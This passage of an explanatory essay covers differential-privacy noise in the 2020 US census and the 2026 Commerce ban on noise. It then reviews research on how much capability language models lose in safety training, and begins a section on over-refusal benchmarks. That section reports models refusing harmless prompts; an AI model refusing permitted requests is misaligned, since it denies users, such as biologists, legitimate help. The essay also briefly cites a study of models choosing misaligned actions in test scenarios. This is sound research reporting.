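The noisy counts for the blocks in a tract don't add up to the tract's noisy total, and many counts are below zero. To fix this, the algorithm first sets the national figures. It then looks for state figures that are non-negative whole numbers, add up to the national figures, and are as close as possible to the noisy counts. It repeats this for counties and each smaller area, down to blocks. This stage, called post-processing, produces an artificial list with one record per person, from which the Bureau makes its tables.

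The Bureau exempted a few figures from noise, including the total population of each state, which determines how many seats the state has in Congress. It called these invariants and left them out of the privacy accounting.

In June 2021 the Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 for the redistricting file, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. (It used approximate differential privacy, with a δ of one in ten billion.) An ε of 17.14 lets an attacker's odds rise by a factor of almost 28 million, so the formal guarantee alone offers very little protection. But that is the worst case, in which the attacker exploits every noisy count at every level. The block-level counts received only a small part of the budget, an ε of about 3, so on their own they let an attacker who starts at even odds become at most 95% confident.

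### Why the same noise matters more in a small place

The unavoidable error of about 14 people in the clinic's count at ε = 0.1 is the same for any population size. It is 35% of a village of 40 people but only 0.035% of a town of 40,000, even though both places get the same privacy protection.

The census used different amounts of noise from the clinic, but here too the same noise is a larger proportion of a smaller count. The Bureau measured its privacy budget in ρ (rho), a unit suited to Gaussian noise, and allocated 2.56 to data about people. If a geographic level gets a share s of that budget and uses it all on one set of counts, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√(2.56s). The table applies this formula to the Bureau's final settings.

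| Level | Share of the budget | Least noise per count (people) | Average population | Noise as a share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County | 11% | 1.9 | 105,000 | 0.002% |
| Tract | 17% | 1.5 | 3,900 | 0.04% |
| Block group | 31% | 1.1 | 1,400 | 0.08% |
| Block | 4% | 3.1 | 41 | 8% |

The nation and the states received the other 38%. The Bureau divided each share among several sets of counts, so each set had more noise than if it had received the whole share. Post-processing then removed some of that noise by combining information from different geographic levels.

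An ethnic group can be small even where the total population is large. In a tract of 3,900 people, 12 of them Samoan, noise of three people changes the total by less than 0.1% but the Samoan count by 25%.

Errors partly cancel when users add areas together. Noise of 3.1 people is about 8% of a block with 41 residents. If 100 such blocks have independent noise, the noise in their total is √100 × 3.1 = 31 people, or about 0.8% of 4,100 residents. Congressional districts have hundreds of thousands of residents, so the noise is a small share of their totals. The same error is a larger share of a small reservation's population. A reservation may also cross county lines, in which case the algorithm would have to add up its total from many noisy pieces. The Bureau dealt with the county-line problem by giving tribal areas their own branch in each state, so that the algorithm could count them directly.

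Removing negative counts causes a different kind of error, because it can move members of a small group to blocks where none of them live. Suppose a county has 50 Native American residents, all on one of its 100 blocks, and the noise on each block has a standard deviation of 3. About half of the other 99 blocks get a noisy count above zero and half get one below, so the errors cancel and the raw counts still add up to about 50. If no count may be negative, only the positive errors remain on those blocks, and the algorithm has to subtract people to bring the total back to 50. The closest set of non-negative counts with the right total leaves about 45 people on the real block and spreads the other five over blocks with no Native American residents.

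Noise alone is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but in this example post-processing consistently moves people from the place where a group is concentrated to places where it is absent. The county total stays correct, so someone who looks only at large areas would not notice the error.

### What researchers found in the data

Much of the early evidence comes from demonstration files. The Census Bureau made these by running 2010 census data through successive versions of its new system, so that users could compare the results with the figures it had already published.

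Alexis Santos-Lozada, Jeffrey Howard and Ashton Verdery used one of these files in *How Differential Privacy Will Affect Our Understanding of Health Disparities in the United States* (2020). They calculated county death rates with the published populations and again with the noisy ones. The number of deaths stayed the same, so any change in the rate came from the population figure. The rates changed more for Black and Hispanic people than for white people, and more in rural counties than in urban ones.

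This happens mostly because the denominator is small. If one of a county's 40 Black residents dies in a year, the death rate is 2,500 per 100,000. If the published population is 14 too low, the rate becomes 3,846. The same error in a population of 40,000 with 1,000 deaths changes the rate from 2,500 to 2,501. But the file that Santos-Lozada and colleagues used came from an early version of the system with a much smaller ε than the final one, so their results overstate the errors in the data the Bureau published.

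Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and others studied electoral districts in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), using later demonstration files with an ε of up to 12.2. They found that the new system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts. An error of a few people hardly matters in one precinct, but errors in the same direction add up when a map drawer puts similar precincts into one district. They suggest that the bias may have arisen because the Bureau tuned the system to be accurate about the largest racial group in each area, which does less to improve accuracy in places where no group dominates.

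*Census TopDown* (2022) had more reassuring results. Using mainly reconstructed data for Texas, it found that map drawers could still make districts with sufficiently equal populations, and that analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, which is important evidence in voting rights cases. The two studies' results are partly compatible, since noise can distort many precincts without much affecting a whole district. The studies differ on how equal district populations need to be and on how much the errors cancel out.

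Comparisons with the published 2010 figures are flawed because those figures had already been through swapping, so a difference between the old and new versions could come from either method. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using the noisy counts from before post-processing, along with two independent runs of TopDown on the same 2010 data. The noisy counts average out to the truth, so comparing them with the published figures over many similar areas reveals bias. Comparing the two runs shows how much the noise matters, since they differ only in their random noise.

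"Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods" found that TopDown, the privacy algorithm used in 2020, was about as accurate as swapping, the method it replaced. The errors from both methods were generally no larger than other errors in the census, but they could be relatively substantial in places with few people. Before post-processing, the TopDown counts were too noisy to use without statistical modelling, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. Post-processing reduces this noise and makes most figures more accurate, even though it introduces bias.

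Other census errors are also unevenly distributed. The Bureau estimated from a follow-up survey that the 2020 census missed 5.6% of Native Americans living on reservations. On a reservation of 2,000 people, that is more than 110 people, far more than the typical noise in the population total for an area that size.

Ryan Steed and colleagues made a similar comparison for school funding in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* (2022). The federal government distributes Title I grants to school districts largely according to how many poor children live there, and it estimates those numbers from imperfect survey data. They simulated how much money would go to the wrong districts because of ordinary data error, then added noise from a differentially private method. Ordinary error misdirected much more money than the privacy noise did, and it particularly disadvantaged marginalised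 students. Changes to the funding rules could reduce the harm from both. The simulation used a hypothetical privacy method rather than TopDown, so it doesn't measure the effect of the actual census noise, but it does suggest that survey error is a greater risk to a district's funding than privacy noise.

Swapping, the older method, was no fairer. The Bureau preferred to swap unusual households because they were the easiest to identify, and in most places minority households are unusual. Miranda Christ, Sarah Radway and Steven Bellovin (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Swapping*, proved that swapping causes larger errors in areas whose racial mix differs more from that of the whole population. In their experiments, differential privacy was about as accurate as swapping for minorities and protected privacy better. Swapping's errors attracted less attention, partly because the Bureau kept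 important details of the method secret. It published the code and noise levels for TopDown, so anyone could calculate the effects of the noise.

### What the mathematics forced and what the Bureau chose

At ε = 17.14, the minimum error that privacy requires in a single count is far below one person, so the Bureau could have published one village's population almost exactly if it had published nothing else. But it publishes billions of figures about the same people, and if all of them were very accurate, an attacker could use them to reconstruct the data. The Bureau therefore has to accept some combination of error, missing tables and weaker privacy, though it can choose which combination.

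The value of ε was one such decision, and Title 13 does not specify it. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describe the total budget as "set as policy, not hard-wired", with a committee of Bureau executives responsible for it. After users complained about the demonstration files, the Bureau raised the total from 12.2 to 19.61, which reduced the noise in data on people by about a third.

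The Bureau also chose how to divide the privacy budget among geographic levels. Giving blocks 16% of it instead of 4% would have halved the noise in their counts, but the other 12 percentage points would have had to come from counties, tracts or other levels. The Bureau chose which populations the figures should describe accurately, too. One of its targets was that, in any area of at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share should be within five percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. A system can meet that target and still produce inaccurate figures for the second-largest group, or for a village of 40 people.

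Post-processing was also optional. The Bureau could have published the raw noisy counts as its official figures with no loss of privacy. That would have avoided the bias against concentrated groups, but the figures would have been noisier, and some would have been impossible, such as minus two children in a neighbourhood. The Bureau required a complete list of artificial people partly because its existing computer systems needed individual records to produce tables.

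These choices could have narrowed the gap in percentage error between the village and the town, but only by making other figures less accurate or weakening privacy. None could have closed the gap while protecting each resident equally.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26) took effect on June 4, 2026. The order, which covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, makes accurate and objective information a primary goal and forbids noise in any statistical product. That leaves the agencies with coarsening (rounding figures, giving ranges or merging categories) and, only as a last resort, suppression (withholding figures).

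The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't go back to its 2010 methods. But the order doesn't override any law, and Title 13 still forbids the Bureau from identifying anyone.

There is a reasonable case for the order's aim. A county council can understand a rounded figure more easily than one that contains random error, and users can see when a figure has been left blank. Without noise, no table will show people living on an empty block. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* accepts that how much disclosure risk to tolerate is a legitimate policy decision, but points out that the order combines such a decision with a rule about methods. That rule is harder to defend, because it applies even where noise would give more useful figures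 for the same privacy.

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made the best-known objection. Her post *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), which other leading researchers co-signed, argues that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. In one of its examples, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau can't publish an exact figure for either industry in either town without revealing a company's data, so it combines the figures for the two industries in each town, and for the two towns in each industry.

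Suppose the Bureau publishes these totals for employees, along with one for the county's two publicly owned companies, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler:

- both industries in South Bend: 27
- breweries in both towns: 32
- publicly owned companies: 35

Every total covers two companies, but this coarsening doesn't hide the size of the North Bend brewery. The last two totals add up to 67, which counts the brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting South Bend's 27 leaves 40, so the brewery has exactly 20 employees. To protect it, the Bureau would have to withhold at least one of the totals or make it much less precise.

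Rounding has the same problem, because Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction theorem applies to any kind of error. If the Bureau rounds every count to the nearest ten, each is within five of the true count. With enough varied counts this accurate, an attacker could rebuild most of the data for a town of 10,000 people. The Bureau can prevent this by rounding more coarsely or publishing fewer counts, but both reduce what users can learn about small groups.

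Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing useful tools doesn't remove the trade-offs. North Carolina's state budget office, which uses the data, reaches a similar conclusion and credits noise with letting the Bureau publish more data for small places and populations (NC OSBM, 2026).

The Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of published data, especially for small areas and groups. APDU, an association of public data users, describes possible effects in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). Even county figures may be hard to publish for some of the 33 Kansas counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. Schools that plan with the number of children of each age may get only five-year or ten-year age groups.

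Missing detail can cause errors as large as those from noise. Suppose 14 of a village's 40 residents are children, but the Bureau publishes only the share for the whole county, which is 20%. A planner who applies that share to the village will estimate eight children, 43% too few. Every published figure is exact, so measures of the Bureau's accuracy will not include the planner's error.

Researchers may still be able to get detailed data in secure facilities under confidentiality agreements. APDU doubts that this will help many rural communities, which often have no facility nearby and little money for access.

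People also disagree about the order's motives. Dwork calls it political and quotes the complaint of an activist group, the Center for Renewing America, that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. At a statistics conference on August 2, Bureau officials denied any political objective, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). One official said that small populations had historically been both the hardest to protect and "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". That criticism of the 2020 noise is fair, but it applies at least as well to suppression.

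Accounts of the same session conflict on what the Bureau will stop publishing. Talking Points Memo, relying on attendees' notes, reported that the Bureau would drop entire data sets. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reported that it was not discontinuing any data products. Both could be roughly right if a product keeps its name but loses many of its tables.

The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, which provides the only local figures on most of its 40 or so topics, including income, education and health insurance. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date for its 2025 one-year estimates open while it looked for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce in September to protest the delay. In Jarosz's *ACS Data Delay* (2026), an online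 discussion among users of the survey, Mark Mather of the Population Reference Bureau thought some loss of detail "seems unavoidable".

The estimates came out on October 29 (Census Bureau, *Updates*, 2026), about seven weeks later in the year than the previous set. These one-year estimates were relatively easy to protect without noise because they cover only places with at least 65,000 people, apart from some simplified tables for places with at least 20,000. Data for villages and neighbourhoods comes from the five-year estimates, which go down to block groups and are much harder to protect without noise.

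On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working to release the next five-year estimates in January 2027. It expects the survey to comply fully with the order by 2029. Until then, it may still use internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. For the 2030 census, it plans to publish demonstration data in mid-2027 so that users can check how much detail small places could lose.

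## How much capability do language models lose in safety training?

Early studies of the census noise compared the noisy figures with 2010 figures that swapping had already altered, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two methods. Measurements of alignment taxes have a similar weakness, because researchers rarely have an unsafe language model that is otherwise identical to the safe one. The losses they report range from more than 30 percentage points on reasoning tests to almost nothing, and some scores rise. Much of this variation comes from differences in training data and method, which suggests that the largest losses are avoidable.

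### Before and after

The usual measure is simple. Researchers test a model before alignment, test it again afterwards, and subtract. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests. If a model gets 74% of questions right before alignment and 70% afterwards, the performance tax is 4 points. If the result is negative, alignment improved the score.

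The "before" model is difficult to choose. Sun and colleagues, like Leike, define it as a model fresh from pretraining. But a model trained only to continue text may fail a test because it hasn't been trained to answer questions. Learning to follow instructions can then raise its score by more than safety training lowers it, so the measured tax may be negative even if safety training reduced the model's capability.

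Most experiments, including Sun and colleagues' own, start instead from an "Instruct" model, which its developer has already trained to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. These experiments measure the capability lost during extra safety training and leave out any lost during the developer's training.

A fairer baseline would be a helpful-only model, which has had all the same training except the safety training. Outsiders can't reproduce one exactly, because developers keep their safety data private. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried two substitutes. For the first, they altered a finished model's weights to disable refusal while leaving most of its other abilities intact. This takes little compute, but the alteration may itself reduce the model's capabilities, which would make the tax look smaller than it is.

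Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same 60,000 ordinary instructions. One copy got another 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 safety examples. Another language model then judged which copy gave more helpful answers to questions that sound sensitive but are harmless. In English, it preferred the copy without safety data 57.9% of the time. When Yoon and colleagues instead disabled refusal in the larger Qwen3-32B, the figure was 57.4%.

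That agreement is encouraging, but the substitutes gave very different results in Chinese, 41.5% and 55.6%. Yoon and colleagues think this is because Alibaba's safety training used much more Chinese than theirs. A matched pair measures the capability lost to one method of safety training, which may not be the method a company used.

Outsiders cannot use either substitute on a closed model because the company does not release the weights. The measurements below come from open models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025.

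### The first results

OpenAI recovered most of InstructGPT's early losses by mixing pretraining text into the later training. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on human feedback lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, at least on tests without worked examples. If that pattern had held everywhere, the performance tax would have disappeared as models grew.

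Another early remedy was to average the model's weights from before and after alignment. If a parameter was 0.2 before and 0.6 after, the averaged model uses 0.4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found this the best of several ways to limit what models forget during training on human feedback.

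Averaging can also undo some of the alignment. Sun and colleagues tested it on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Plain safety training lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, from 67.3 to 57.1. It raised the score on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to harmful requests, from 56.6 to 97.3. The averaged model scored 64.0 on IFEval and 77.3 on StrongREJECT, so averaging recovered about two thirds of the lost instruction-following but removed about half of the safety gain.

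### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model gets safety training after it has learned to reason. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

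The experiment used two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about each request before refusing. The reasoning score below is the average score on three tests in mathematics and science.

| Stage of training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8 | 16.7% |
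| After learning to reason | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight processors and lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. A plausible explanation is that the model saw the same short thought so many times that it learned to think less about everything. That may not fully explain the loss, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

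The average loss of 7.1 points from SafeChain is uncertain because two of the three tests are small. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the model solved 12 before the training and 9 after. On GPQA, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 58.6 to 51.5, but each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The drop on MATH500, from 91.6 to 87.4, is harder to attribute to chance because that test has 500 problems.

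Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. The first, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, lost only 1 point after training on SafeChain. This may be because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the model's existing reasoning. Its harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. The second, LIMO, lost 8.1 points, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because LIMO became no safer, we can't use its loss to estimate how much capability a model gives up for safety.

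Huang and colleagues write that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results show a trade-off for two datasets and one training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing good answers, might give different results.

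### The same training can help one model and hurt another

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a model whose alignment can be turned up or down after training. They added one extra layer to it and trained only that layer, using an AI model's judgements of which answers were more helpful, honest and harmless. The model then calculates two scores for each possible next word, one with the extra layer and one without, and combines them:

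score = λ × (score with the layer) + (1 − λ) × (score without it).

At λ = 0 the model behaves as it did before alignment, and at λ = 1 it behaves as trained. At λ = 2 the layer's effect on each word's score doubles, so a word that scores 2 without the layer and 3 with it would score 4.

The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Alignment strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
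|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 82.2 | 57.0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 77.8 | 60.1 |
| λ = 1 | 72.7 | 60.7 |
| λ = 2 | 65.5 | 54.7 |

At normal strength, the same procedure lowered Qwen's score by 9.5 points and raised Llama's by 3.6. Qwen lost 16.7 points only at double strength, which a developer would have little reason to use if it did this much harm. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

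Alignment at double strength also lowered Qwen's score on the second turn of a conversation from 7.0 to 5.6 out of 10, while its first-turn score rose. The preference data contained only single questions and answers, so the model had learned to treat each message on its own. When Zhu and colleagues gave the model more practice with longer conversations beforehand, its second-turn score fell only from 7.2 to 7.1, so most of the loss came from the lack of such conversations in the data.

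The amount of training matters too. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on human preferences for helpful answers. With the full dataset, its average on five general tests fell from 76.9 to 71.5 and its alignment score rose from 61.6 to 65.4. With a random subset of the same data, the general average was 74.8 and the alignment score 64.8. The subset therefore produced 84% of the improvement for 39% of the loss. (It did worse than the full dataset on a coding test, so even this saving wasn't uniform.)

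### Removing the harmful part of each update

Sun and colleagues designed OGPSA to keep safety training from disturbing general skills. Like DP-SGD, it alters the gradients before using them to update the model.

Take a model with only two parameters, and suppose that the gradient of its safety error is (1, 3). Ordinary training moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, say by (−0.01, −0.03). This lowers the safety error by about

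0.01 × 1 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.10.

Now suppose that the gradient of the model's error on factual questions is (1, −1). The same step changes that error by

(−0.01) × 1 + (−0.03) × (−1) = +0.02,

so the model gets slightly worse at facts. Over many steps, small losses like this can add up.

OGPSA subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies along the factual gradient. Multiplying the safety gradient, (1, 3), by the factual gradient, (1, −1), number by number and adding the results gives 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2. Dividing by the squared length of the factual gradient, 2, gives −1. The overlapping part is therefore −1 × (1, −1) = (−1, 1), and subtracting it from (1, 3) leaves (2, 2).

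A step of (−0.02, −0.02) changes the factual error by −0.02 + 0.02 = 0. It lowers the safety error by 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.08. The model still makes 80% as much progress on safety, without getting worse at facts.

To protect several skills, OGPSA subtracts the overlap with each of them:

new gradient = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂ − …

Here g is the safety gradient, and u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the gradients of all the protected skills. In a model with two parameters, protecting two skills could leave safety training with no direction to move in. A real model has billions of parameters, so removing a few directions usually leaves many others.

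Sun and colleagues protected two skills, helpfulness and truthfulness, using up to 200 examples of each. OGPSA recalculates the important directions every few steps because they shift as the model changes. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, plain safety training cut the model's score on SimpleQA, a hard test of short factual questions, from 3.3 to 1.6. The score was 3.4 with OGPSA, but only 1.5 when the researchers calculated the directions just once, at the start.

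The method protects only the skills that its examples cover. With only helpfulness examples, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.9. The calculation also uses a linear approximation of the error, which is accurate only for very small steps.

### Comparing the remedies

Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with other remedies on the same Qwen model, which they trained for safety first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. "Low-rank" training limits the changes in each block of weights to a few patterns, so it adjusts far fewer numbers. "Mixed data" adds 10,000 general examples to the safety data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and AdvGLUE tests whether a model still understands text altered to confuse it. Higher scores are better throughout.

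| Method | StrongREJECT (safety) | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 | 77.6 |
| Plain safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 | 66.9 |
| Weight averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 1.6 | 72.3 |
| Low-rank | 100.0 | 29.4 | 64.8 | 0.0 | 63.2 |
| Mixed data | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.5 | 74.9 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 | 72.4 |

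OGPSA cut the loss on IFEval from 12.4 points to 0.4 and still scored slightly higher than plain training on StrongREJECT. But it lost more on MMLU, 2.9 points instead of 1.4, and still lost 5.2 points on AdvGLUE. Sun and colleagues also report an "average gain" that combines safety and capability scores. A large rise in safety can offset a fall in capability, so the separate scores are more useful here.

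OGPSA left a bigger loss in Llama 3.1 8B. Two rounds of plain training lowered that model's IFEval score from 67.3 to 43.3. With OGPSA, the score fell to 57.7, nearly 10 points below where it started.

Low-rank training, which adjusts fewer parameters, did worst on every capability test in the table. Poor settings may partly explain this. Zhu and colleagues found that low-rank training is very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In one comparison, a tenfold change in the learning rate lowered a model's score for preferred answers from 41.5 to 11.3. A fair test of low-rank training would need to tune its settings as carefully as those of the other methods.

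These remedies also make training slower. A single round took 1 hour 49 minutes with the plain method, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and 4 hours 5 minutes with mixed data. OGPSA therefore removed part of the performance tax but added a development tax of about 60% to this stage of training. Many developers would probably accept that trade, because safety training is a small part of a model's total cost.

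### A safety method for reasoning models

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar subtraction in reasoning models, but only when a safety update would make reasoning worse. It leaves an update unchanged if it would improve both safety and reasoning, whereas OGPSA would discard the benefit to reasoning.

SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring each response on whether the reasoning identifies a harmful request, whether any of the text is harmful, whether the answer matches the reasoning, and whether the answer is useful. The training also includes mathematics and coding problems to maintain skills the model might otherwise lose.

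The researchers tested SAVeR² on versions of DeepSeek's R1 model. The table shows averages over five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Parameters | Before | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8. Five other methods that the researchers tried on the same model scored between 67.8 and 83.5 on safety and between 60.0 and 63.5 on the capability tests. SAVeR² scored higher on both, so the other methods had not reached the frontier of the trade-off between safety and capability.

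The paper describes the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", which is nearly true of the average scores but not of every test. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. It would have fallen to 30.1 without the mathematics and coding problems, and to 32.5 without the subtraction. The two remedies together therefore recovered less than half of the loss. The full R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU.

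The averages may also understate how much capability safety training removes, because the "after" models had extra training in mathematics and coding that the "before" models lacked. A better baseline would be a copy of each "before" model given the same extra training but no safety training. If that copy of the smallest model had scored 49, for example, the smallest model's apparent gain of 1.5 points would become a loss of 1.6.

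### Alignment data in pretraining

Developers can also start alignment during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. About 1% of one model's pretraining text was synthetic documents in which AI systems are tempted to misbehave and choose not to.

They then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two actions, and asked it to choose one as an AI assistant. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios from sources the researchers had not used to write the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, so these figures may overstate the improvement in real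 use.

After both models received the same later training, the one trained on alignment documents averaged 45% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. Most of the difference came from a few tests. It scored 74% on easy science questions, compared with 85% for the ordinary model, and 55% on a test of physical common sense, compared with 66%. Both models scored 62% on instruction-following.

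Adding the documents only in the last tenth or hundredth of pretraining reduced the average drop to about 2 points and changed which skills declined. The science score fell by only 2 points, but MMLU fell from 53% to 47%.

This comparison has a better baseline than most because Tice and colleagues controlled all of the models' training data from the start. But each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so they trained each version only once. Two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different scores, and nobody knows how much of a 2-point difference would remain if the experiment were repeated.

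### What a shrinking loss implies

A better method can show that an earlier loss was avoidable. Plain safety training lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 12.4 points, but OGPSA lowered it by only 0.4 at a slightly higher level of safety, so at least 12 points of the IFEval loss were avoidable. Some of that improvement may have come from a tradeoff with MMLU, on which OGPSA scored 1.5 points lower, but a different method might avoid that loss too.

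The unavoidable loss may still be greater than zero. If successive methods lose 12 points, then 4, then 0.4, the next might lose nothing, or 0.4 might be the minimum. Algorithms for private learning of thresholds improved in a similar way, but researchers knew that the last one was close to the best possible because they already had a lower bound. Experiments on language models can't establish such a bound.

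A capability loss that stays the same through several attempts to reduce it isn't necessarily the smallest possible. Most safety training methods start with a finished model, so they could all share a weakness that different training from the start would avoid.

### What the tests miss

A model's average score can rise even when it gets worse on most tests. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports how another safety method changed the scores of four small models on five tests. Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, stayed level on one test, lost between 1.5 and 2.3 points on three, and gained 9.1 on TruthfulQA. Its average change is +0.7 points with TruthfulQA and −1.4 without it. Two of the other three models also show an average gain with that test and a loss without it. TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids falsehoods, which is partly an aim of alignment, so counting it as a general capability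 can hide losses elsewhere.

Some tests have also become so easy that a model can lose some ability and still answer nearly every question. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 of them poor at telling the best models apart. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many reported taxes of one or two points may therefore be no larger than the random variation between runs.

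A larger problem is that mathematics and general knowledge questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so they can show that a model has forgotten how to solve an equation but not that it has become too cautious about medicines. Yoon and colleagues therefore used harmless questions that sound risky. On two of their three question sets, refusals explained only a small part of the difference between the aligned and unaligned models. Even when both models answered, the judge often preferred the unaligned one because its answer was more practical or covered more of the subject.

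## What do refusals, filters and delays cost, and which users pay most?

Some drawbacks of safety measures don't appear in mathematics or general knowledge scores. A model may refuse a harmless question, a filter may pass a biologist's request to a weaker model, or a developer may hold back a new model. These drawbacks are usually small on average, but they heavily affect people in a few professions and, with some models, people who write in languages other than English.

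### Refusing harmless requests

XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, has 450 prompts. Of these, 250 are safe but often sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The other 200 are unsafe, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, a second AI model classifies the answers to the 250 safe prompts, and the over-refusal rate is the share classified as refusals. A model that refuses 25 of the 250 has a rate of 10%.

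OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that look toxic, on subjects such as violence, privacy and self-harm. Its subset OR-Bench-Hard contains the prompts closest to the line between safe and unsafe.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused much more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, apparently because a single alarming word can trigger a refusal even when the meaning is plainly innocent. The scoring doesn't explain the difference, since two AI judges, one built on Meta's Llama and the other on Alibaba's Qwen, agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals.

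*SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new test questions, found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless borderline questions.

This is good evidence that current models trade one kind of mistake for the other, but it doesn't show that they have to. Over-refusal also varied by topic. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. If over-refusal were simply a result of caution about danger, we might expect more of it on questions about crime.

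Test writers choose these questions because they are difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. If one request in 200 is borderline and a model refuses 20% of those, it wrongly refuses one request in 1,000. But it wrongly refuses one in five requests from someone whose job consists of borderline requests.

*RefusalBench* (2026) looks at one such job. It gives 18 leading models 141 prompts about biological research and calculates

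J = (share of dual-use requests refused) − (share of benign requests refused),

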